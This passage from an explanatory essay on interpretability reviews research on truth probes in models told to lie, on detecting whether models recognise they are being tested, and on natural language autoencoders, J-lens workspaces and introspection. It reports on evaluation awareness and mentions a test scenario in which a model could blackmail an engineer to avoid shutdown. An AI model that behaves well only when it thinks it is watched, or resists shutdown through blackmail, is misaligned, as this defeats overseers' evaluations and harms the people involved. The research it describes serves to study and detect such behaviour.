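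Tiwari and colleagues found that when Gemma was instructed to lie, the general truth direction still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. But Gemma often failed to lie. In a sample of 800 statements, it answered "True" to 710, and 40.3% of its answers were correct. Reversing every answer would have made only 59.7% correct, so the direction can't simply be tracking Gemma's answer. It might still be tracking how strongly Gemma favors one answer, because that could vary with the truth of the statement even when the answer stays "True".

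Researchers could test whether the direction represents the statement's truth or the model's answer by switching the decoded value from "true" to "false". If the model uses the direction as the statement's truth, its answer should change from "True" to "False" when it is instructed to be honest, and from "False" to "True" when it is instructed to lie. If the direction represents the answer, the edit should push the model towards "False" under both instructions.

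### Splitting a truth probe into sparse features

Tiwari and colleagues tested the general truth direction only under the instruction to lie, but they examined which parts of it affect the answer. They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features at layer 20 of Gemma. If feature i has weight zᵢ and direction vᵢ, the score of a probe with direction w is approximately

w·h ≈ z₁(w·v₁) + z₂(w·v₂) + …

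They ranked the features by the size of w·vᵢ, which measures how well a feature aligns with the probe, and separately by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give fewer than one.

They then removed features that were high in both rankings, which changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing equally large sets changed about 6% if the features were high only in the probe's ranking, and 1% if they were random. Over five samples, however, the three averages were 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%, and on statements not used to make the rankings, the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. The effect also depends on the cutoff, since removing 96 shared features changed 31% of answers but removing all 126 changed only 10%.

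A further comparison included the whole truth direction and features chosen in other ways, with 16 features in each set:

| What was removed | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1 |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1 |
| Features with the highest gradients | 5.4 |
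| Random features | 0.8 |

The model uses the truth direction, which affects its answers, but the probe's weights alone don't show which features matter. A feature contributes zᵢ(w·vᵢ) to the score, so even one that aligns closely with the probe contributes nothing when it is inactive. When Tiwari and colleagues accounted for activity, 16 features had nearly the same effect as the whole direction. Gradients alone did no better than alignment.

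They chose this direction partly because the features that logistic regression probes relied on varied with the penalty on large weights, even though training accuracy was at least 98% whatever the penalty. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the 30 features with the largest weights in a probe trained without a penalty had an overlap of 0.62 with those of a lightly penalised probe and only 0.07 with those of a heavily penalised one.

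The direction of the changes gives a hint about what the features represent. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, while the share of correct answers fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. These totals imply that at least 70 of the 86 changes were on true statements, which Gemma had labelled honestly despite its instructions. We would expect this if the features mark a statement as true and Gemma was failing to invert that mark. We would also expect it if the features promote the word "True" and Gemma was closer to changing its answer on those statements. Removing the same features when Gemma is instructed to be honest would help distinguish these explanations.

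These results all come from a small preprint on one model, one layer and one autoencoder. Tiwari and colleagues say the results don't establish a general mechanism of deception.

### Decoding awareness of being tested

Test-awareness is harder to label than truth, because researchers can check whether a statement is true but not whether the model took a prompt for a test. They measure it indirectly by asking the model afterwards, searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or training probes. They typically build a probe by taking the difference between the model's average activations on prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and on prompts such as "You are talking to a real user".

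The first two measures can disagree. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the UK AI Security Institute asked the models after an interaction, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned a test without being asked in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A model that mentions tests less often may therefore still recognise them more often. But asking afterwards also gives the model a new prompt, which may lead it to notice clues that played no part in its original behaviour.

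Changing the decoded direction has affected behaviour in several experiments. Donnelly and colleagues report that Abdelnabi and Salem changed safety-relevant behaviour by steering along such a direction, though the size and even the sign of the change differed between models. Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints to its Python code only during tests, and steering it towards "deployment" made the hints rarer. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests when the company suppressed internal representations related to being tested.

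In the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector built from a prompt that announced a test and a matched control prompt. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the transcripts from nine alignment tests. In six of the tests, the model had shown almost no sign of awareness before any subtraction. In the other three, it remarked on being tested less often as the researchers subtracted more of the vector. So the vector influences what Opus 4.6 writes about tests, but these results don't show that its good behaviour depends on recognising them.

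A vector built from one pair of prompts reflects every difference between them. If subtracting the vector makes a model misbehave, the model may have been behaving well because it recognised a test. But the vector may also represent a general suspicion of odd requests, which can make a model cautious with real users too.

### How much depends on the prompt

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much a probe direction depends on the choice of prompts. He wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and wrapped the same task text in each. Two directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged only 0.37, an angle of about 68°. Random directions in a space this large would be close to 90° apart, so the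 pairs share something, but most of each direction depends on the wording.

The wording can even reverse the apparent relationship between model size and test awareness. Earlier studies had disagreed on whether larger models are more aware of tests, as measured by how well a direction separates test prompts from real requests. Across four Qwen2.5 models, Noël found a correlation of +0.94 between size and this score with one pair of framings, but −0.82 when he changed only the framing for ordinary use. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. Four models are too few to estimate that percentage precisely, but two other model families also showed both positive and negative correlations.

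The standard set of test items causes a separate problem. Its examples of tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and its examples of ordinary use are requests from real users. A classifier that saw only which words occurred in each item told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also scored directions built from shuffled labels, which carried no information about tests. These reached between 70% and 116% of the scores that one earlier study had published. Studies usually report the layer whose AUROC is furthest above or below 0.5, and the best of many layers will look good by chance.

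Noël says his results concern the measurement and don't show whether models represent being tested. They do show that a direction from one pair of prompts is poor evidence about which model is more aware of being tested. He estimates that comparing models reliably would take about nine pairs, if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest. Researchers could likewise repeat an intervention with directions from several pairs to see whether the behaviour changes in the same way.

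### A model with a known answer

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing labels. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they take a prompt for a test. Further training removed most discussion of tests from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol, which provides a label for each prompt. The result is a model organism, a model deliberately given a property so that researchers can study that property.

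The symbol's frequency depended strongly on whether the prompt described the task as an evaluation. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5.0% of answers when the system prompt only identified the model as a member of the invented family, and in 94.3% when the prompt added that this was an evaluation. When the prompt said that it was not an evaluation, the rate stayed below 1% on every dataset. Without either statement, the symbol appeared mostly in answers to prompts with exam-like formats, including 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

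Probes built on the original model, before it learned the symbol, predicted the symbol poorly. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four datasets, ranging from 0.51 to 0.85. The Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into the words it makes more likely, reached 0.72. Activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about an activation, reached 0.63. These are the best results from many variants and positions, so they probably overstate how well the methods work. The dataset where the probe scored 0.85 also contains a shortcut, because the first word of the prompt predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97.

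The direction that worked best for steering predicted the symbol no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.49. Adding it raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%. As in the earlier two-unit network, later layers respond to a change along the direction, but the ordinary differences between prompts along it are little help in predicting whether the symbol will appear.

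The labels also have limits. The symbol was associated with the original model's remarks about test questions (a rank correlation of 0.42) but not with its suspicions about the purpose of a request (−0.09). In simulated tasks with tools, the symbol was rare even when the prompt announced an evaluation, so its absence doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise a test. Some of the probes' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels. The results are still a warning, because the clues were conspicuous and the model had learned to signal them.

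### Putting activations into words

Natural language autoencoders, developed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, describe an activation in words without needing a question or a label. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural language autoencoders*, describes the method as a round trip from an activation to text and back. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, measured by the share of the activations' variance that the reconstructions explain. This measure doesn't require the text to be readable or accurate, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on another Claude model's summaries of text, which gives the descriptions their style, and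 then penalise the verbaliser for drifting from that style. The finished autoencoders' reconstructions explained between 60% and 80% of the variance.

They applied the method to Opus 4.6 in 16 kinds of test, checking 50 random positions in each transcript. They counted a transcript as aware if the description at any of those positions mentioned a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of the 16 kinds of test, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, one description of the situation was "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, 2 counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing tests.

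The share of transcripts counted as test-aware rose when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away. More realistic prompts lowered the share or left it unchanged. The researchers conclude that this measure tracks the model's awareness but is only useful for comparisons, because a share of 20% doesn't mean the model believes there is a 20% chance it is being tested.

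The descriptions also contain invented details. For example, one description of a text on Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an online report of experiments, found 64% accuracy for Opus 4.6 on claims about a text's theme and 24% on claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend relying on themes that recur across neighbouring positions. Anyone can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but this doesn't work for a claim about what the model was thinking.

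*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also tests whether good reconstruction requires accurate descriptions. It trains two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from ordinary summaries and one from summaries that Claude had filled with falsehoods. The one trained from ordinary summaries explained 70% of the variance, though only 7.6% of its claims were plausible by the end of training. The one trained from false summaries explained 68%, though 99.3% of its claims were judged implausible. Its descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for most of the reconstruction. The model was small and had little training data, so the percentages don't carry over to Opus 4.6, but the experiment shows that an autoencoder can get a high reconstruction score even when its descriptions are almost entirely false.

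Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a reason to expect this. Suppose a description reads: "This state is active on words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news." The first half identifies the state, which is enough for the reconstructor. The second half is an explanation of what the state does, and the reconstruction score might not change if it were false. Where the second half does affect the reconstruction, training favors it for bringing the vector closer to the original, whether or not it is true.

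The argument has been applied to test awareness. Steering, realistic prompts and comparisons with ordinary use show that some internal state of the model differs between tests and deployment. But a state that responds to artificial wording or a benchmark's format would differ in the same way, so these checks don't confirm that the model believes it is being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested some descriptions by intervention. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd or even numbers, so this is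 good evidence that the state affects the choice through something like the expected reward. Šekrst and Geld accept the causal effect but argue that the added vector may work like an extra instruction in the prompt, which leaves open whether the state is a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

For test awareness, the evidence shows an effect in the opposite direction, in which changing the state changed the descriptions. A corresponding test would edit a description from "this is a safety test" to "this is a real request" and check whether the model then behaves as it does when a realistic prompt convinces it that the request is real.

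### Warning signals, explanations and edits

How much of this matters depends on what the decoded concept is for. A developer who wants a warning when a model may be lying needs a signal that reliably predicts lies. A copy of the concept that no later layer uses would be enough, provided it stays accurate on new prompts and after further training. Noël's results are therefore a more serious problem for such warnings than those of Tiwari and colleagues.

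Even a stable signal can be a poor basis for judging individual conversations. Suppose a model takes 100 out of 10,000 conversations for tests, and a probe flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest. The probe flags 90 conversations correctly and 495 wrongly, so the model takes only about 15% of the flagged conversations for tests. That may be good enough to choose which transcripts a person should read first. Natural language autoencoders can be useful in the same way. In one experiment, they helped an automated investigator discover why a model with a deliberately planted motive behaved oddly, even without access to the model's training data. The investigator could follow up a false description with further questions, though this took some time.

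The claim that a model behaved well because it recognised a test is causal, so it needs evidence that the model uses the concept of a test. Researchers need the same evidence when they edit out test awareness to see how a model would behave in deployment. The edit has to remove the concept completely without disturbing others, as in the experiments on grammatical number. One control is to apply the same edit while the model answers ordinary requests that it doesn't take for tests. If its behaviour gets equally worse there, the edit has probably weakened its caution in general, and its misbehaviour in the edited tests is weak evidence that recognising a test had been preventing it.

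## Does matching content show where the basis of a capacity lies?

If a model does use a concept that a probe decodes, a researcher may also want to know where in the network a capacity has its basis, meaning the internal states it depends on. One method is to look for a state whose content matches what the system perceives or reports, and to conclude that the basis lies there. By this reasoning, if the value decoded at layer 20 is "garden" whenever the model answers "garden", then layer 20 is where the model keeps track of Anna. Well before anyone applied this inference to language models, neuroscientists used it to search for the basis of conscious experience, and philosophers disputed it.

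### The matching-content doctrine

A neural correlate of consciousness is, roughly, the brain activity that goes with a conscious experience. The philosopher David Chalmers defined it more exactly in 2000. For an experience with a particular content, such as seeing a vertical line, the correlate is a minimal neural system in which representing that content is sufficient, under certain conditions, for the content to be conscious. "Minimal" means that no part of the system would be sufficient on its own.

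The words "under certain conditions" matter because no group of neurons could produce an experience in a dish. Chalmers therefore distinguishes the total correlate, which is everything in the brain that together guarantees the experience, from the core correlate, which is the part most closely tied to it. The core is sufficient only while the rest works normally. For the vertical line, the core might be a population of neurons in the visual cortex, while the total would also include the brainstem activity that keeps the person awake. That activity is the same whether the line is vertical or horizontal, so a search for matching content would never find it and could at best find the core.

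Noë and Thompson (2004), in *Are There Neural Correlates of Consciousness?*, call the assumption behind searches for these correlates the matching-content doctrine. It says that for every visual experience there is a minimal neural system whose activity is sufficient for the experience and whose content matches that of the experience. They trace the doctrine's appeal to a demand for explanation, because if nothing in the brain state corresponded to the features of the experience, the link between them would look like a brute correlation. Matching content seems to meet this demand without requiring a spatial correspondence, since the neurons for a patch on the left don't have to be on the left of the brain.

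### Binocular rivalry

The best-known evidence comes from binocular rivalry. When each eye sees a different picture, people mostly see the two pictures alternate every few seconds rather than a mixture. The pictures don't change, so brain activity that follows the stimulus should stay the same, while activity that follows the experience should alternate with it.

Logothetis and his colleagues recorded from single neurons in macaques that had learned to report what they saw. Noë and Thompson describe three of these studies:

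| Year | Brain areas | Neurons whose activity followed the monkey's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | MT, which responds to motion | 22% |
| 1996 | V1, V2 and V4, early and intermediate visual areas | About a third, with a larger share in V4 than in V1 and V2 |
| 1997 | IT and STS, areas of the temporal cortex that respond to objects | 90% |

In the 1997 study, a neuron in IT might respond to a butterfly but hardly at all to a sunburst pattern. With one picture in front of each eye, the neuron fired strongly when the monkey reported the butterfly and almost stopped when the monkey reported the sunburst, although the butterfly was still there. Chalmers concluded that V1 was unlikely to contain the correlate, because its neurons mostly did not follow the monkey's experience. He considered IT a natural candidate, or at least a "lower bound", since the correlate might lie further along the visual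 pathway. He called the evidence suggestive, not conclusive.

The results for MT show that a neuron's activity can follow an experience without matching its content. Half of the MT neurons that followed the monkey's report fired when the monkey saw their preferred direction of motion. The other half fired when that direction was present but the monkey saw the opposite one. A decoder trained on the monkey's reports could use either half equally well. But if a neuron's content is the direction it normally prefers, the second half represented the direction the monkey was not seeing.

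Noë and Thompson argue that even the neurons in IT don't match the experience. They distinguish a match, where two states have the same content, from mere agreement. A photograph of birds in a blue sky agrees with the sentence "there are birds in a blue sky", but also shows the shade of blue and the position of each bird. Similarly, a neuron may respond to a vertical line in one part of the visual field, but a person sees the line against a background and at a position relative to their own body. Noë and Thompson doubt that any neural system of this kind could have such content, because only the whole animal has a point of view.

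Bartlett and McLaughlin (2004), in *Have Noe and Thompson cast doubt on the neural correlates of consciousness*, reply that the doctrine survives. They reconstruct each argument against it as having two premises: the doctrine implies some claim Q, and Q is false. They argue that Noë and Thompson never find a Q for which both premises are true. In *Sorting Out the Neural Basis of Consciousness* (2004), Noë and Thompson respond to a point made by Bartlett, McLaughlin and another commentator, that photographs and beliefs can also represent things from a point of view, so having a perspective doesn't require being a whole animal. Noë and Thompson accept this but say that perceptual experience also involves a practical grasp of how things would look if one moved.

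Other critics thought the standard was too high. Hohwy and Frith objected that if a match requires the same content in the same format, only another photograph could match a photograph. Noë and Thompson call this a fair point, but ask how much the content of neurons must agree with an experience to justify explaining the experience by what those neurons do. If each brain area agrees with only part of the experience, the basis is probably spread across many areas, and everyone already knew that vision depends on many areas. They concede that if a system both correlated with an experience and fully matched its content, it would be hard to deny that the system is part of the basis.

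That concession may be too generous. Even a perfect match would leave open whether the site produces the experience or only receives its results.

### Why a match is weaker evidence than a mismatch

In 2012, Aru, Bachmann and colleagues distinguished the neural correlates of an experience from its prerequisites and its consequences. All three can vary with what a person experiences. In rivalry, a signal that helps determine which picture is seen is a prerequisite. It predicts the experience but may occur before it. In the 1997 study, the monkey pulled the left lever when it saw the sunburst and the right lever for other pictures. The motor command to pull the left lever was a consequence of seeing the sunburst, so someone recording from the motor cortex could have decoded "sunburst" very well, but that would not show that the monkey's visual experience is based there.

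Some consequences of an experience are hard to distinguish from its basis. Brain imaging in the late 1990s showed that binocular rivalry engages frontal and parietal areas, which might have been part of the basis of the experience. In 2014, Frässle and colleagues tracked what people saw from their eye movements and pupils, so participants didn't have to report it. Much of the frontal activity disappeared, which suggests that it had more to do with reporting the experience than with having it.

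Transformers produce matches at many sites because information tends to stay in the running total. If one layer adds Anna's location, a probe could decode "garden" at each of the next twenty layers, even if the model uses it at only one of them.

If the decoder never fails, a mismatch seems to be better evidence than a match, because a site that carries the wrong content can't be supplying the right content. Suppose exactly one of ten candidate sites is the basis, and that the basis and five of the other sites carry the matching content. With a perfect decoder, a match at one site raises the probability that it is the basis from 10% to about 17%, and a mismatch lowers it to 0.

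Suppose the decoder misses the content 30% of the time. The probability that a given site is the basis and shows a match is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The probability that it isn't the basis but shows a match is 0.9 × (5/9) × 0.7 = 0.35. A match still raises the probability that the site is the basis to 0.07/0.42, or 17%. A mismatch no longer excludes the site, but it lowers the probability to 0.03/0.58, or about 5%.

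V1 is a real example. Chalmers's doubts about it came from recordings of single neurons in monkeys. In 2000, Polonsky and colleagues used brain imaging in people and found that activity in V1 rose and fell with the picture they reported seeing. This shows that a mismatch can depend on the method of measurement, though it doesn't prove that V1 is part of the basis. Noë and Thompson add that a neuron's apparent content can change with the task. Some neurons in the rivalry studies preferred a direction or orientation when the monkey had to judge it, but not when the monkey only had to stare at a spot.

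The report must also be accurate, because if a person misdescribes an experience, the content at the site that produced the experience won't match the report. A mismatch can also arise because the site serves another capacity. Dehaene and Naccache cite an experiment in which a visual illusion changed how large an object looked but not how people's hands reached for it. A state that guides the hand could represent the correct size while the person reports the wrong one. That state would be a poor candidate for the basis of the report, even though it would be a good one for the grasp.

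### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers who study language models can do more than match content, because they can also change a model's internal states and weights. But different interventions may point to different locations for the basis of a capacity, and the standard example is factual knowledge.

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced a method called causal tracing, along with ROME, the editing method described earlier. To trace where a model keeps the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a researcher runs it on "The Eiffel Tower is in" three times:

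1. Run the model normally and store its internal states.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower", so that "Paris" becomes much less probable.
3. Keep the noise but restore one internal state to its value from the first run.

The more the third run restores the probability of "Paris", the larger that state's tracing effect. Meng and colleagues found large effects in the feed-forward blocks of middle layers, at the last token of the subject. They concluded that facts are stored there, and their editing method, ROME, changes the weights in one of those layers.

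If that were right, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest. Hase and colleagues tested this in 2023 and found that the tracing effect at a layer hardly helped predict whether an edit to that layer would change the fact. One variant of the editing task did show some relationship, but even there the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing effect did.

Causal tracing restores an activation, so it shows where information about the subject passes on its way to the answer. ROME instead changes weights, and it can succeed in any layer that can add "Rome" to the running total before later layers use it. In a more extreme example, Wang and Veitch later found that optimised edits at randomly chosen places changed a model's behaviour as effectively as training the whole model.

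Location can matter for editing. In 2024, Guo and colleagues chose which components to edit by their role in recalling facts, not just by their effect on the output. Edits to the components that look up a fact held up better when the question was rephrased and were harder to undo with further training. So the results of Hase and colleagues are stronger evidence against one way of locating facts than against the idea that facts have a location.

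### A lens for what a model could say

The closest counterpart to the search for a neural correlate is an Anthropic study, Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They looked for internal states that Claude models can put into words, then examined what else those states do. Most of the results concern Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here records how a small change in each entry of h at layer ℓ would change each entry of the final layer's activations. Gurnee and colleagues average this table over 1,000 prompts, over token positions t, and over t′, which can be the same position or any later one:

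J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

The lens then multiplies h by J_ℓ, rescales the result, and applies the model's own final step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones h tends to make the model output, now or later. The averaging matters because a state might lead to the word "lightning" in one unusual prompt without generally standing for lightning. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labels.

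Each token thus has its own direction in the space of activations. Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once, so Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that are sums of a few of these directions, each with a positive weight. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

Swapping two concepts means measuring how much of each concept's direction the state h contains and exchanging the two amounts. If h consists of 5 units of "soccer", 1 unit of "rugby" and a remainder, the new state has 1 unit of "soccer", 5 units of "rugby" and the same remainder. Asked to think of a sport and name it, the model answered "Soccer" before the swap and "Rugby" after it.

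The lens picks out directions by their effect on output, so some connection with the model's reports is guaranteed. The results on reasoning are more informative. Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the intermediate concept "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, so the model seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained some "8".

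They also represented concepts without using the lens, by taking differences between average activations as a simple probe does. They split each of these vectors into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part:

| What they swapped | Reports: new concept among the five most probable answers | Reasoning: new answer the most probable |
|---|---|---|
| Directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
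| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | No effect | 6% |

The remainder made up about 93% of the variance of the vectors in the first experiment and 85% to 90% in the second. So most of what a simple probe picks out lies outside the J-space, but the small part inside has most of the influence on these answers. A researcher who took the whole probe direction to be the basis of the answer would include much that contributes little to it.

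### Matching content that a task doesn't use

Two further experiments distinguish whether content is present from whether the model uses it. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and one of several tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected when the passage contained a sentence in French.

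Before the swap, the decoded language perfectly matched the language of the continuation, although the continuation didn't depend on that state. Critics of the matching-content doctrine should expect this failure. But the experiment doesn't show that the continuation makes no use of the J-space, because the swap left the passage's tokens unchanged and the model could still have detected the language from them. The experiment also used only eight passages.

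The second experiment avoids the problem by making the swap at every position. A model that continues a text with lines of a fixed width has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. Gurnee and colleagues found almost no numbers in the lens while the model did this, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties didn't change where the model broke the line. When they asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Numbers appeared even when the model only had to give the first letter of the count, and the swap changed that answer from "F" to "S".

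In the line-breaking task, the model broke its lines in about the right places, so it must have carried the count in a form that the lens doesn't detect. A researcher who looked for the count only in the J-space would have found nothing and might have concluded that the model wasn't counting.

The lens can also miss concepts that aren't single tokens, because it has no directions for them. Swaps worked poorly for number words, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them along directions that differ from the lens's. In the first third of the layers, the lens produces mostly noise, either because there is nothing to read or because it can't read what is there. A test that didn't use the lens suggests that the model's representations change at around that depth. When the researchers fed the model a mixture of two country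 names, early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, while layers from about 38% of the way through settled on one country or the other.

A broader test removed the ten most active directions at each position. In the largest version of this ablation, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice exams and sentiment judgements barely changed. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from its own text.

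### Is the J-space a workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with the global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious by entering this workspace. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who developed a leading version of the theory, call the discovery of the J-space a landmark in consciousness research. They see parallels in the J-space's limited capacity, its use in reports and deliberate reasoning, and the many parts of the model that read from it.

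Dehaene and Naccache describe differences between the brain and Claude that bear on location. Their theory predicts workspace neurons with long connections, concentrated in certain areas of the brain. In Claude, the same units carry content inside and outside the J-space, so its location is a set of directions and a range of layers rather than a separate part of the network. The brain also sustains the contents of its workspace through loops, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last. Dehaene and Naccache think that successive layers, and the text the model has already written, may partly compensate for the lack of loops.

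One experiment shows why it can matter which copy of a concept a researcher finds. The prompt mentioned croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and the model had to name either the country they implied or a different one. Removing "France" from late layers of the workspace made the model less likely to say it under both instructions. Removing it from early layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it say "France" about five times as often when it was supposed to name a different country. The content was the same at both depths, and only the interventions showed that the early copy mattered mainly for avoiding the word.

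Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long separate three claims in their contribution to the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. The next is that these representations form a single stream, for example because they compete for entry or share the mechanisms that update them. The strongest is that the stream has the structure global workspace theory describes, including separate modules that all receive the same broadcast. They find strong support for the first claim and want more evidence for the other two.

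They also warn that if Claude has a workspace, the J-space is probably only an approximation of it. The vocabulary has separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien", but a workspace might represent all three the same way. It might also have a representation for "sheepdog", which may not be a single token. The J-space could therefore miss some of the workspace's content and include some directions that don't belong to it. These results don't settle whether Claude has experiences. Butlin and colleagues remain very uncertain about that, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that a further question remains once we understand how conscious information is processed.

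### Does a correct report show that the model represents its own state?

The search for matching content relies on reports, and some researchers have asked models to report on their own internal states. In 2025, Lindsey at Anthropic added a vector for a concept to a Claude model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The model sometimes answered yes, but rarely did when he had injected nothing. Gurnee and colleagues got a similar result with directions from the lens. When they injected the direction for "lightning" while the model read the user's message, it usually reported lightning when asked, and didn't mention it earlier in its answer.

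Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a correct report isn't enough to establish introspection in a strong sense. The report must also depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain, which they call privileged access. And it must come from a second-order representation, one that is about another internal state. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of its activation vector exceeds a threshold would have privileged access and often be right, but it need not represent its own states as such.

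Some earlier experiments fail even the first condition. In one design, researchers derive labels from a model's own activations and test whether the model can learn to predict them from examples. Singh and colleagues found that probes given only the word embeddings predicted such labels at least as well as the models did. They also replaced one set of labels with labels from a probe trained on shuffled data. The new labels still corresponded to a direction in the activations but no longer to the meaning of the text, and the models did little better than always choosing the more common label.

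Lindsey's design meets the first condition, because nothing in the text reveals the injection. But the model's state was unusual on every trial with an injection, so a model that detected only that something was odd would give the same answers. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but they left the activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell the two cases apart. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude model.

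Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reject the contrast between detecting an anomaly and introspecting. They count detecting a change in one's own internal state as introspective access if the report depends on the change, the evidence is internal, and the change doesn't translate directly into the answer. They kept the text fixed, injected a concept at one of ten token positions, and asked the model which position it was. Three models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Random vectors of the same size gave results below chance, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the success. These figures come from 100 test concepts for each model, drawn from the 300 the model had located best in an earlier calibration.

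Zou and colleagues also found that sets of 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers affected whether a model reported any position, while one or two "router" heads in a later layer affected which position it reported. When they set the gate heads' outputs to those from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs to those from an injection at another, the model usually named the second position. Restoring the gate heads' normal outputs suppressed the reports, even though the router heads still supplied a position.

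Changing the heads' outputs gave good evidence about the basis of the reports, without any search for content that matched them. It doesn't settle the dispute, because heads could do all this by responding to an unusual state and passing on its position, without representing the state as the model's own. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to call introspection. The empirical question is whether the model has a second-order process that researchers can disrupt separately. If they could switch off the reports while the injected concept kept influencing the model's other answers as before, the process behind the reports would at least be distinct from ordinary use of the concept.

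Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that most selectively copy J-space content from one position to another. The model then reported an injected concept 9% of the time, down from 54%, but its most probable next token changed at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% when they disabled random heads. Reports therefore depend on these heads far more than ordinary prediction does. But the heads relay the concept itself, so disabling them would prevent a report regardless of whether the model represents "lightning" or represents that it is thinking of lightning.

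## How does inference from neuroimaging differ from inference about a neural network?

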